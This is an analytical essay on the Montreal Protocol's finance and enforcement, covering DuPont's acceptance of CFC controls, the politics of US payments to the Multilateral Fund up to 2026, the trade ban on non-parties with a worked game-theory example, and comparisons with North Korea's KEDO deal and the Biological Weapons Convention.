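Substitutes alone have not ended another use of methyl bromide. Exporters fumigate timber, grain and fruit with it to kill pests before shipment, and the treaty does not limit this. TEAP's methyl bromide committee reported in July 2026 that the practice was continuing despite effective and safer alternatives, and that the gas's concentration in the atmosphere had stopped falling. Over the past decade, New Zealand and China have sharply reduced their consumption, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs. The committee attributed New Zealand's large fall in emissions from this use to its emission policies and safety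 standards.

Governments required an end to halon 1301 production without having a full substitute. Developed countries stopped producing it in 1994, although no substitute could match it in aircraft engines and cargo holds. They could do this because existing cylinders and fire systems held a large stock. In 1991, UNEP estimated that this stock might maintain existing systems for up to 45 years after production stopped. TEAP's fire specialists now expect the stock to run out around 2035, give or take four years, which is close to the original estimate.

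Aircraft designs now in production will rely on halon 1301 for at least another 50 years. The European Union and the United States have approved a substitute called 2-BTP, but it has not replaced halon in engines or cargo holds. Aircraft companies are reluctant to invest in it because governments may restrict it under new rules on PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds, many of which break down very slowly. If the existing stock of halon 1301 runs out before aircraft stop needing it, the parties may have to allow new production of a chemical that developed countries stopped making more than 40 years earlier.

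### When the substitute needs a substitute

HFCs solved the ozone problem but contributed to climate change. Kilogram for kilogram, HFC-134a warms the climate about an eighth as much as the CFC-12 it replaced, so the switch at first helped both the ozone layer and the climate. But by 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mainly because companies needed replacements for CFCs and HCFCs and more people were buying cooling equipment. Without the Kigali Amendment, HFC emissions would nearly triple between 2020 and 2050, according to projections cited by the Ozone Secretariat.

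The Fund has had to decide whether to pay the same company twice. Its agreement with India ruled out further money for closing CFC plants that had switched to HCFCs, even if the treaty changed later. In 2007 the parties brought forward the HCFC deadlines and told the Fund's Executive Committee to revise its rules on second conversions. By 2015 the committee had approved up to $385 million over 17 years to end China's HCFC production, but its members still disagreed about plants elsewhere that had already received money to give up CFCs. UNEP had warned in 1991 that the Fund would face two changes, first to transitional chemicals such as HCFCs and then away from them. The Kigali Amendment added a third change for companies that had moved to HFCs.

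## United States industry and the decision to pay

American companies expected to sell many of the chemicals that would replace CFCs, so they stood to gain from a worldwide ban and from public money that helped customers buy the replacements. But their interest in a ban does not by itself explain why the United States was the Fund's largest donor. A company can want CFCs banned everywhere without wanting its government to pay for conversions in India. The US government also made the two decisions separately. It agreed to limits on CFCs in 1987 and to the Fund in 1990, after coming close to refusing the Fund.

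### How DuPont came to accept controls

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. When the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that these gases destroy ozone, the company replied that nobody had proved it. The next year, it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting the ozone layer.

The promise cost nothing for more than a decade. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and in 1980 the EPA proposed limiting the remaining uses. Producers and hundreds of companies that used CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the proposal. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, let the proposal lapse.

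In September 1986 the Alliance said it would accept a reasonable worldwide limit on the growth of CFC production capacity. DuPont endorsed international limits within days. The concession was modest, since neither asked for cuts, but it separated American producers from European ones, who still opposed nearly all new controls.

DuPont accepted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 but resisted going further. Early in 1988 three senators reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the 1975 promise. He answered on 4 March that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts in emissions. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, reported that ozone had thinned over the populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

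### What moved the company

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation at Montreal, treats the prospect of domestic rules as the most important factor in his history *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to act on the agency's own 1980 proposal. The settlement required the EPA to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. American producers could therefore expect domestic limits even without an international agreement.

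The aerosol ban, a purely national rule, had already taken away much of the American producers' market while European companies kept theirs. European CFC exports rose by 43 per cent between 1976 and 1985, according to Benedick. If the EPA had halved American CFC use on its own, DuPont would have lost sales at home while ICI in Britain and its other foreign rivals carried on as before. A treaty with the same cut would bind them all. American producers wanted to bind their rivals because they expected domestic rules, so the two motives are hard to separate.

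Many Europeans suspected that American companies had substitutes ready and were using an environmental scare to sell them. Benedick dismissed this, though as chief negotiator he had a reason to prefer an account that credited science and diplomacy.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe took the commercial motive more seriously in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), a study of DuPont's strategy. They argued that CFCs had become a commodity with thin profits, and that few companies could make the promising replacements chemists had already identified. International limits would therefore shrink the CFC business and create a more profitable one in replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe also gave weight to the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

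Parson disputed claims about what DuPont could have known. Producers had halted most of their research in 1981, so in 1986 they did not know which compounds would pass toxicity tests or what customers would pay for them. The later market supports his doubts, since the new chemicals took over only about a fifth of the demand for CFCs. A company that had planned to replace one large chemical business with another would have been disappointed by the volume, although higher prices partly made up for it.

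Robert Falkner, a scholar of international relations at the London School of Economics, argued in *Business Power and Conflict in International Environmental Politics* (2008) that companies never formed a united front. Foam makers and refrigerator manufacturers wanted cheap CFCs for as long as possible, while CFC producers wanted predictable rules. In his account, DuPont moved in 1986 to head off something worse. Once controls were certain, the large producers used their technical knowledge to steer governments towards HCFCs and HFCs and towards timetables that suited those chemicals. If he is right, industry influenced the form and speed of the phase-out more than the decision to have one.

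The timing supports Benedick and Falkner's explanation for 1986, when the EPA's deadline was just over a year away and scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The timing of DuPont's 1988 announcement points to the science instead. In the twenty days between Heckert's letter and the announcement, no substitute came closer to market and no rival took on a new obligation, but the evidence changed. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had served on the panel that assessed it.

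The prospect of extra profit probably made the announcement easier. The EPA's rules for carrying out the treaty gave existing producers free production quotas. The agency expected these producers to make billions of dollars in extra profit as supply fell and CFC prices rose. Congress responded in 1989 with a tax on the chemicals.

Liability is the motive with the least evidence. A person with skin cancer could hardly have proved that one company's gas had caused it. But after the March 1988 findings, DuPont could no longer tell a court or its customers that the science was unsettled, and it had already published a promise to act on such findings.

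### What companies stood to gain from a fund

None of these motives required the United States to pay anyone. DuPont could have closed its CFC plants, and Congress could have banned CFCs, without the United States giving any money to Article 5 countries.

Companies had other reasons to want a fund. If India and China stayed outside the treaty, they could expand CFC production and use the chemicals in cheap refrigerators for export. If they joined and switched to substitutes, they might buy HFC-134a and compressors from American suppliers. India also wanted substitutes on favourable terms, which chemical companies feared could mean giving up control of their patents. A fund that paid for licences at commercial prices would let the companies keep that control.

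The fund also posed a risk to the producers because its money could equip competitors, as it did when China later used part of a grant to build its own HFC-134a plant. On balance the producers gained from the fund, but only indirectly, and they shared the gain with every foreign company that sold the same products. DuPont had far more at stake in the control timetable than in the fund.

### The reversal of 1990

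Meeting in Helsinki in May 1989, governments declared they would end CFC use by 2000 and work out how to finance the change in developing countries. By early 1990, negotiators had agreed on much of the outline of a fund. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, supported an American contribution.

In May 1990 the American delegation surprised a preparatory meeting in Geneva by saying that the United States would not support a new fund and that the World Bank could meet the need from money it already had. The decision came from the White House, where chief of staff John Sununu and budget director Richard Darman opposed new money.

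US officials worried more about the precedent than the cost. Negotiations on a climate treaty were approaching, and developing countries could cite the ozone fund when they asked for much larger sums. The US share of the ozone fund would be a quarter of the proposed budget of $160 million to $240 million, or $40 million to $60 million over three years. The new tax on CFCs, which started at $1.37 a pound in January 1990, raised hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

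The administration's refusal to support the fund quickly drew objections. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to President George H. W. Bush. Congress was then working on changes to the Clean Air Act that would end CFC production at home, and its members were reluctant to let factories in other countries continue. Other donor governments, which had been ready to contribute, criticised the refusal. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and host of the coming London meeting, appealed to Bush directly. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group formed ten years earlier to stop regulation, also urged the administration to support the fund.

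In mid-June, less than two weeks before ministers met in London, Sununu announced that the United States would contribute after all, on the conditions that the World Bank have a central role and that the treaty state that the arrangement set no precedent. Both conditions influenced the final text. The Bank became an implementing agency, though not the manager the administration wanted. Article 10 of the Protocol states that the financial mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental problems. The preamble's reference to a predictable need for money also helped avoid setting a precedent, because nobody could predict the cost of climate change.

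It is hard to rank the pressures on Bush, since they all arrived within about five weeks and pushed the same way. Industry's main contribution may have been to make it harder for an administration sympathetic to business to claim that it was protecting American companies from the fund, since those companies wanted it. But Thatcher's appeal and the letters from Congress might have been enough without industry's support. India and China also had leverage, because without money they were likely to stay out, and the London meeting would have produced a tighter treaty that left out two large countries.

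Once the United States had agreed to pay, the debate in Washington moved to how and when to do it. In 1997 GAO expected the country to contribute about $39 million a year for the next three years, and it advised on how to avoid $2 million to $3 million in interest costs by using a different payment method.

### The money that stopped in 2025

Thirty-five years later, another administration decided that the Fund was not worth paying for. Much of the industry again supported the Fund, but this time without success.

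The American contribution has no budget line of its own and comes from the International Organizations and Programs account, which also supports various United Nations bodies. In June 2025 the administration asked Congress to cancel $437 million in that account, including the money for the Montreal Protocol (Schonhardt, 2025, *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol*). The Rescissions Act, which Congress passed in July, took back nearly $7.7 billion of foreign affairs funding in all (Climate Leadership Council, *Fiscal Year 2026 Foreign Affairs Appropriations, Explained*).

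The House of Representatives then proposed no money for the account in the 2026 fiscal year, as reported in E&E News' *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs*. Congress passed the final law early in 2026. In the explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, negotiators from both chambers gave the account $339 million and said that the State Department should follow the practice of earlier years. They set no amount for the Fund under that heading, but told the secretary of state to consult Congress and submit a plan within 60 days showing which organisations would get money. The Global Environment Facility, by contrast, had its own line of $150.2 million in the same agreement.

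*Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026), a paper on the politics of cooling chemicals, attributes the halt in US payments to Congress. That is right for the money cancelled in 2025, although the administration had asked for the cancellation. For 2026, Congress funded an account from which the administration could have paid, but it left the choice to the administration, which had already tried to cancel the contribution. A budget line naming the Fund would have made the money harder to withhold.

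The amounts were as follows.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| United States share of new contributions, 2024–2026 | $115.6 million |
| Amount due each year | $38.5 million |
| Amount due for 2025 and 2026 together | $77.1 million |
| That sum as a share of the Fund's 2024–2026 budget | 8% |
| 2026 appropriation for the whole account | $339 million |
| Part of that appropriation reserved for the Fund | None |

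The United States had historically supplied about a quarter of the Fund's revenue, but its default removed only 8 per cent of a three-year budget because that budget included a large carry-over. The money left at the end of the period was still more than four times what the United States owed for two years. The surplus hid the effect of the default, and American delegates could also cite it to argue for a smaller budget.

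The stop did not directly affect the small trust fund that pays for treaty meetings and the Ozone Secretariat, because its account is separate from the Multilateral Fund's. The trust fund had $4.7 million in cash at the end of 2025, less than a hundredth of what the Multilateral Fund had available that year. The secretariat expected the trust fund's cash to fall to $3.4 million by the end of 2026, and its head warned in July 2026 that the cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031.

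### Why industry could not save the contribution

The industry's position had changed little since 1990. Kevin Fay, executive director of the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy (formerly the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy), told Schonhardt that American support for the international process helped promote the country's technology and jobs abroad. Josh Klein, a former Democratic Senate aide, called the Fund critical to creating markets for American products in developing countries. The United States Chamber of Commerce had campaigned for the Kigali Amendment on similar grounds.

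Business had also succeeded recently in Washington. In 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires cuts in HFCs, and President Trump signed it. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022. Both measures had support from both parties, which was rare for climate measures.

But those victories concerned controls. The administration's 2026 budget request kept money for the EPA to carry out the HFC law at home and cut the money for other countries, the same division that companies could have made in 1987. Even at home, observers expected by April 2026 that the EPA would propose delays of up to ten years in parts of the HFC programme, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. Some companies had also challenged details of the programme in court, including tracking codes on refrigerant cylinders and the method for sharing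 out HFC allowances. Still, neither Congress nor the president had tried to repeal the law. The United States remained a party to the Kigali Amendment in October 2026, according to *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026).

The companies therefore kept most of what they valued. A national HFC law opened a market for their newer products, and American membership of the treaty protected their access to foreign markets. Neither depended on the annual American contribution to the Fund. If the Fund spends $1 million converting an air-conditioner factory in an Article 5 country, and the factory then buys refrigerant from an American company, the company makes the sale whether the money came from the United States or Germany. As long as other donors pay, an American exporter loses only the sales from projects that the Fund can no longer afford without the American contribution,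 and in 2025 the Fund had more money than it could spend.

In 1990, a US refusal to pay into the Fund could have kept India and China out of the treaty. By 2025, both had been members for more than thirty years and had accepted limits on HFCs. The Fund still mattered to their compliance, but American companies no longer had to fear that a missed US contribution would leave the world's two most populous countries outside the rules.

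Klein's claim about markets also needs better evidence. Schonhardt reported that countries such as India often buy American-made products when they want air conditioners without harmful chemicals, but gave no sales figures. American manufacturers face strong competition from Japanese, Chinese and European ones. The growing use of propane, ammonia and other natural refrigerants also takes business from companies that sell patented chemicals.

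### The American position in 2026

The United States kept taking part in decisions about the Fund after it stopped paying. At the Bangkok meeting in July 2026, its delegates questioned the expert panel's method in detail and suggested that the panel use the record of HCFC projects to estimate how cheaply countries could cut HFCs. They joined the European Union and Canada in resisting a Cuban proposal to ask the Executive Committee to reconsider funding for the smallest users, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They also joined discussions on halons, inhalers and the organisation of the expert panels.

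The American complaint that the Fund was requesting more than it needed may have been sound, and donors that were still paying agreed with much of it. But the complaint could justify at most a smaller contribution, and the United States was contributing nothing. The European Union reminded delegates that the Protocol calls on developed countries to contribute.

In November the parties agreed on a budget with $360 million in new contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The United States did not block the agreement, but the agreement does not commit Congress to pay. If the American share stays at 22 per cent, the country will owe about $26 million a year from 2027, a third less than before. A future administration might find the smaller bill easier to accept, but one that would not pay $38.5 million is unlikely to pay $26 million.

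The United States left the Green Climate Fund in January 2026 but has stayed in the Multilateral Fund. Industry may deserve some credit for this, since companies wanted the country to stay in the ozone treaty, but they seem not to have had enough influence to make it pay.

### Reactors for North Korea

Four years after reversing its position on the ozone fund, the United States agreed to offer North Korea an inducement that no American industry had asked for. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, let inspectors monitor the freeze and eventually dismantle the site. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, and deliveries of heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was running.

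The United States, South Korea and Japan created the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to carry this out. It had an executive board, a professional secretariat in New York and a clear list of things to supply. The European Union joined the board in 1997.

| | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Two, of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003 | None; about a third of the work done |
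| Fuel oil | 500,000 tonnes a year after a smaller first delivery | About 3.5 million tonnes by late 2002 |
| South Korean money for the reactors | 70% of the cost, or about $3.2 billion | About $1.1 billion |
| Japanese money for the reactors | About $1 billion | About $0.4 billion |
| United States money | Fuel oil and running costs, with no fixed total | About $404 million |

The oil deliveries came close to the total due by 2002, but they often arrived late, mainly because of Congress. Republicans won control of both houses less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them regarded the agreement as a reward for blackmail. The Clinton administration had made it without a treaty, so the Senate had never voted for it. Congress appropriated less than the oil cost, attached conditions and required the president to certify that North Korea was behaving, so KEDO had to borrow and run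 up debts with suppliers.

American companies did little to counter this. South Korea's state electricity company had the main construction contract, and the oil went to North Korea, which bought almost nothing from the United States. In *A History of KEDO* (2012), Robert Carlin, Joel Wit and Charles Kartman, former American officials who worked on the agreement, describe how little political backing the organisation had in Washington. Two of them had worked for KEDO, so they were not neutral, but the repeated delays in funding support their account.

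The American payments were still substantial. They averaged about $45 million a year over nine fiscal years and reached $90.5 million in 2002, more than twice what GAO expected the country to pay the Multilateral Fund each year in the late 1990s. An administration with a strong security reason to pay could therefore get money from a hostile Congress for years without an industry lobby. The money arrived late and in uncertain amounts, which made it a weaker inducement, since fuel promised for winter is worth much less if it arrives in spring.

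North Korea's conduct makes the comparison less direct. In 1996 a North Korean submarine ran aground in South Korea while landing commandos, and work on the project stopped for months. In August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and Tokyo suspended its support for a time. Negotiations over wages, liability and site access also took years. Workers poured the first concrete for a reactor building only in August 2002, so the reactors would have missed their 2003 target even if nothing else had gone wrong.

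Two months later American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, a second route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its plutonium work and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO suspended construction at the end of that year and formally ended the project in 2006.

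The plutonium freeze had held for eight years, so the inducement achieved something even though the reactors were never finished. Steadier American funding would probably have brought the oil on time and given North Korea one less complaint, but it could not have kept the project alive once the donors believed that the only recipient was building a bomb by another method. The Multilateral Fund never faced that problem in the same form, because it had well over a hundred recipients and could deal with a breach by one of them without losing its reason to exist.

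## Trade bans, donor self-interest and obligations tied to payment

A government that turned down the Multilateral Fund's money could not carry on as before, because members of the Montreal Protocol were to stop trading CFCs with it. Donors expected a thicker ozone layer to save lives at home, which gave them a reason to pay regardless of the Fund's design. The treaty said that recipients' ability to comply would depend on the money. Each of these three factors may explain results that would otherwise be credited to the Fund's committee, voting rule or budget.

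### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 of the Protocol, "Control of trade with non-Parties", contains the ban (reprinted in UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 2003). Parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. From 1993 they also had to refuse products from non-parties that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosol cans. They agreed not to offer new subsidies or export credits for CFC plants in those countries.

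Negotiators had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, experts judged this impracticable and the parties never adopted it. A customs officer can test the gas in a refrigerator but can't easily tell how a circuit board was cleaned.

The ban had two purposes. It put pressure on countries to join, and it stopped companies from moving CFC production to a non-member and selling to members from there, a shift economists call "leakage". *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also credits the ban with preventing leakage. A non-member could keep trading with members if it showed the parties that it was meeting the treaty's limits and reported its data.

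### How the ban changed each country's best choice

Barrett argues that the trade ban made joining more attractive as more countries joined. Suppose ten identical countries use CFCs. Giving them up costs each country $10 million, and trade in the affected goods with each of the other nine is worth $5 million to it. The ban stops members and outsiders from trading these goods with each other. The example leaves out health benefits because a country benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it joins, and its own cuts make little difference.

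| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining ($ million) | Gain from staying out ($ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 45 | Stay out |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | Stay out |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | Stay out |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | Join |
| 9 | 35 | 0 | Join |

For example, if six other countries have joined, a country that also joins keeps $30 million of trade with them and pays $10 million to give up CFCs. If it stays out, it can trade only with the three remaining outsiders, and that trade is worth $15 million. Without a ban, it would trade with all nine countries either way, so it would always be $10 million better off staying out.

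The tipping point is between five and six other members. With N countries, a conversion cost of C and trade worth T with each partner, a country gains by joining once more than (N − 1)/2 + C/(2T) others have joined. Here that is 4.5 + 1, or 5.5. Cheaper substitutes and more valuable trade both lower the tipping point.

In the example, however, no country wants to be the first to join. A more general model in Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, has the same problem whenever outsiders can retaliate with their own trade barriers. The Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite a 2015 statistical study by the economist Ulrich Wagner, who found that early members drew in others because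 of the trade restrictions.

The two researchers then tested the idea in a laboratory with groups of players. Under one rule, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to contributions to a shared good. Under the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to reach the tipping point voted for it. Groups tried the link more often under the first rule but were less likely to cooperate successfully, and they did better overall under the second. Governments may not behave like players in a laboratory, but the result suggests that a trade ban is safer when many countries adopt it together. The same would apply to controls on AI chips.

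A threat to stop trading must also be believable, because carrying it out hurts the country that made it. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was believable, because members that shut out foreign CFCs also protected themselves against leakage. He contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol's penalty, which required a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to one.

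Barrett wrote in 2008 that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions had never been imposed because the threat was enough. But the import ban applied from 1990, so this seems true only in that the main countries outside the treaty joined before the ban did them much harm.

### Suspending North Korea's trade

Treaty members can lose trade too. When a member breaks its limits, the parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of its rights under the treaty. They used suspension for the first time in November 2025, against North Korea (UNEP, *Decision XXXVII/12*, 2025).

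| Year | HCFC production (ODP tonnes) | Production limit | HCFC consumption (ODP tonnes) | Consumption limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

The limits came from North Korea's own plan to return to compliance. It exceeded them very slightly in 2021 and by a wide margin in 2023. The parties seem to have objected as much to its silence as to the tonnage. They had cautioned it in three earlier decisions, one of which, published by UNEP, gave it until 31 March 2025 to explain itself and supply its missing data for 2023. North Korea supplied the data but no explanation.

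The suspension of HCFC trade lasts until North Korea complies or the parties decide otherwise. In 2024 the country consumed about 30 ODP tonnes more than it produced, so imports met roughly 58 per cent of its use. A suspension would therefore hurt if every exporter observed it, but North Korea could still make its own HCFCs.

North Korea had no representative at the meeting, and the parties adopted the decision without substantive discussion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. One delegate called the decision a "clear escalation" towards hard sanctions. It is weak evidence that the parties would do the same to a large trading country, because few exporters had much to lose and international sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme already restricted its trade. Those sanctions had also held up equipment for its Fund project, so the country had once had a reasonable excuse.

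### What donors expected to gain at home

Before the Montreal meeting in 1987, the EPA favoured strict limits, but others in the Reagan administration, including the Office of Management and Budget, doubted they were worth the cost. The president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the matter with a study, in which it concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost.

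Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that such calculations explain why the United States led the effort on ozone and then rejected the Kyoto Protocol. He took the ozone figures from the EPA by way of Barrett's work, and the climate figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. All the figures cover only the United States.

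| $ billion | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, all parties | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol, all parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto limits, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the climate figures in 1990 dollars, but the gap between them is far too large for that to matter. The EPA projected that more than five million Americans would die from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if the world halved its use of CFCs. On these figures, the limits were worth adopting even if no other country followed.

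Other countries' cuts were still worth about $2.2 trillion to Americans, going by the difference between the first two rows. The EPA expected the ozone layer to lose 50 per cent of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted and 1.2 per cent under the treaty. Developing countries accounted for much of the expected growth in CFC use. Even if their membership secured only a thousandth of that $2.2 trillion, it would have been worth about $2.2 billion to the United States, roughly thirteen times what the country agreed to pay the Fund from 1991 to 1996. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) similarly argues that the benefits were high enough for rich countries to pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries.

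Sunstein points out that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, so many developing countries had less to gain from cuts than richer countries and needed side payments before they would accept them.

He applies the same reasoning to Britain. As Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, he set out to explain why Britain was much slower than the United States to accept limits on CFCs but readier to accept them on greenhouse gases. Britain exported CFCs, and its Kyoto target was not very demanding.

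### Objections to the cost-benefit explanation

The EPA wanted controls, so it had a reason to produce a high estimate of their benefits. It also used a low discount rate, which gives more weight to lives saved a century later. But the EPA would have had to overstate the benefits 170-fold for the treaty's costs to exceed them. The Council of Economic Advisers, which had less reason to favour regulation, reached a similar conclusion.

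The climate figures depend more on assumptions. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States from $91 billion, if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, to $852 billion, if they could not trade effectively. They estimated the benefits of a treaty that barely slowed warming, so a stronger one might have looked better. Magraw (2008), *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, discusses the differences between the two protocols and the use of cost-benefit analysis. According to an editors' summary published with Sunstein's article, Magraw, an environmental lawyer, thought the comparison played down important differences between the two problems and doubted that the method was reliable.

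Sunstein concedes that many officials never saw these figures. He claims only that they had an intuitive sense that one treaty was a bargain and the other was not. That is plausible, but it makes his argument hard to test, because almost any decision can be attributed to what officials thought they would gain.

His argument also explains support for limits on CFCs better than it explains payments to the Fund. The same estimates were available in 1990, when the White House nearly refused to contribute. In 2025 the United States stopped paying, although Americans still benefited from a thicker ozone layer. A donor can get that benefit while leaving others to pay, because a factory conversion that Germany funds protects Americans just as well.

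### Obligations that depend on payment

The London Amendment of 1990 gave developing countries a way to respond if donors did not pay. It added a paragraph to Article 5 saying that their capacity to meet the limits, and their compliance with them, "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. India had wanted a stronger clause making its obligations strictly conditional on receiving both.

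The amendment also set out what a country could do if the help did not arrive.

1. The country notifies the Ozone Secretariat in writing that it has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because finance or technology has been inadequate.
2. The Secretariat sends the notice to all the parties at once.
3. The parties consider it at their next meeting and decide what to do, taking account of the promise of help.
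4. Until then, nobody can use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the country. The parties can extend this protection.

Suppose a country had to freeze its CFC use in 1999 and the Fund had refused to pay for its largest factories. It could give notice in March and be safe from sanctions until the parties met later that year. The parties might then find more money, allow more time or decide that the country had not tried hard enough. The clause gave a country temporary protection and a hearing but did not cancel the limit.

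Countries do not appear to have formally used the procedure. That could mean that the threat worked, or that the Fund paid enough that no country had a good case for using it. Either way, recipients had leverage because they could withhold something specific that donors wanted. If donors did not pay to close a large CFC plant, its emissions could undo cuts they had already paid for at home.

The timing probably helped recipients more than the wording did. The Fund began work in 1991, and Article 5 countries faced their first CFC limit in 1999, so they had eight years to see whether donors were paying before having to comply. Donors also had leverage, because the Executive Committee could withhold later grants from a country that did not perform.

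The 1992 climate convention says in very similar terms that what developing countries do will depend on finance and technology from developed ones, but donors were still late with the money they promised. At first, developing countries had to do little under the convention beyond submitting reports and adopting general policies, so donors stood to lose far less if they withheld these than they would have lost from a new CFC industry in India.

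The clause could matter again for HFCs. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, in the 2025 talks on how to estimate the next budget, some delegates objected even to describing funding as "stable" because they feared raising false expectations. The parties kept the word, but the $695 million budget they adopted in November 2026 was well below the expert panel's lowest estimate. A country that misses an HFC limit in 2029 may have a better case under the clause than any country had in the 1990s, if it can show it needed the money.

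### Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. In Article X, members promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, such as vaccines and disease control. They also promise to apply the treaty without hampering members' economic or technological development.

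| | Multilateral Fund | Article X |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A budget every three years | None stated |
| Who pays | Listed donors, each with a share | Members in a position to help |
| What the money buys | The extra cost of meeting set limits | Peaceful cooperation in general |
| If help does not come | A country can notify the parties and gain temporary protection | No effect on the duty to comply |

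Germany, Japan, the United States, the European Union and others have paid for some laboratory safety, disease surveillance and training in developing countries, and they report this work as cooperation under Article X. But they would have done much of it anyway for reasons of health or security. Because the article names no sum, nobody can say what share of the promise they have kept.

Attempts to make the promise more concrete have mostly stalled. From 1995 to 2001 members negotiated an additional protocol with inspections and a committee on cooperation, until the United States rejected the draft. In 2006 they set up a three-person support unit. In 2011 they added a database to match requests for help with offers, but it got little use. At the end of 2022 they agreed to develop a mechanism for cooperation and assistance, and gave the task to a working group that decides by consensus.

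The working group came close to a deal in December 2024 but did not reach one. It then missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, so the mechanism was still not in place at the start of 2026. The drafts under discussion relied on voluntary contributions, so even a deal would not have required any government to pay. The next full review of the treaty is due by 2027.

Developing countries have had some leverage, mainly over the negotiations. Many object that export controls on biological equipment, which about forty governments coordinate through the Australia Group, conflict with Article X. Because the treaty's members decide by consensus, these countries can hold up progress on verification until they get more on cooperation. They cannot make compliance itself conditional on aid the way the Protocol does. A government that threatened to develop anthrax weapons because it had not received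 laboratory equipment would lose support and probably any chance of getting the equipment.

The comparison therefore supports tying payment to obligation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tie, because Article X also lacks a budget and a list of donors, and forgoing a weapon usually requires no factory conversion whose cost a country could claim.

### The Fund without the ban, and the ban without the Fund

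The example of ten countries shows how the ban and the Fund could have strengthened each other. If a fund pays the full $10 million cost of giving up CFCs but there is no trade ban, a country gains $45 million whether it joins or not, so it has no reason either to refuse or to accept. If it could also earn money by selling cheap CFCs to countries that were cutting production, it would do better by staying out. The fund would then have to pay more than those profits, on top of the cost of conversion.

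Suppose five of the ten countries join to protect their own people's health. With the ban alone, a sixth country still gains more by staying out ($20 million) than by joining ($15 million). If a grant covers its costs, it gains $25 million by joining, and each later country has an even stronger reason to follow.

A large country that makes most of its own refrigerators has less trade to lose. If its trade with each of the other nine is worth only $1 million, it prefers to stay out even after all the others have joined, because it would pay $10 million to keep $9 million of trade. A grant of more than $1 million would make joining worthwhile. This may be why the ban alone did not bring in India and China. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* credits the combination of incentives and penalties with making the treaty self-enforcing.

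The trade ban alone could persuade a country that depended on exports to join the treaty. South Korea first expanded CFC production outside it, then joined in 1992 without money from the Fund. In *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), the policy researcher Duncan Brack attributed this decision to the prospect of being shut out of Western markets.

The Kigali Amendment is a partial test of whether countries will join when funding is available but no trade ban is in force, because its ban on HFC trade with non-parties does not begin until 2033. Most Article 5 countries have already ratified it. But they knew the ban was coming, and they had already spent decades in a treaty that earlier trade restrictions had helped to build.

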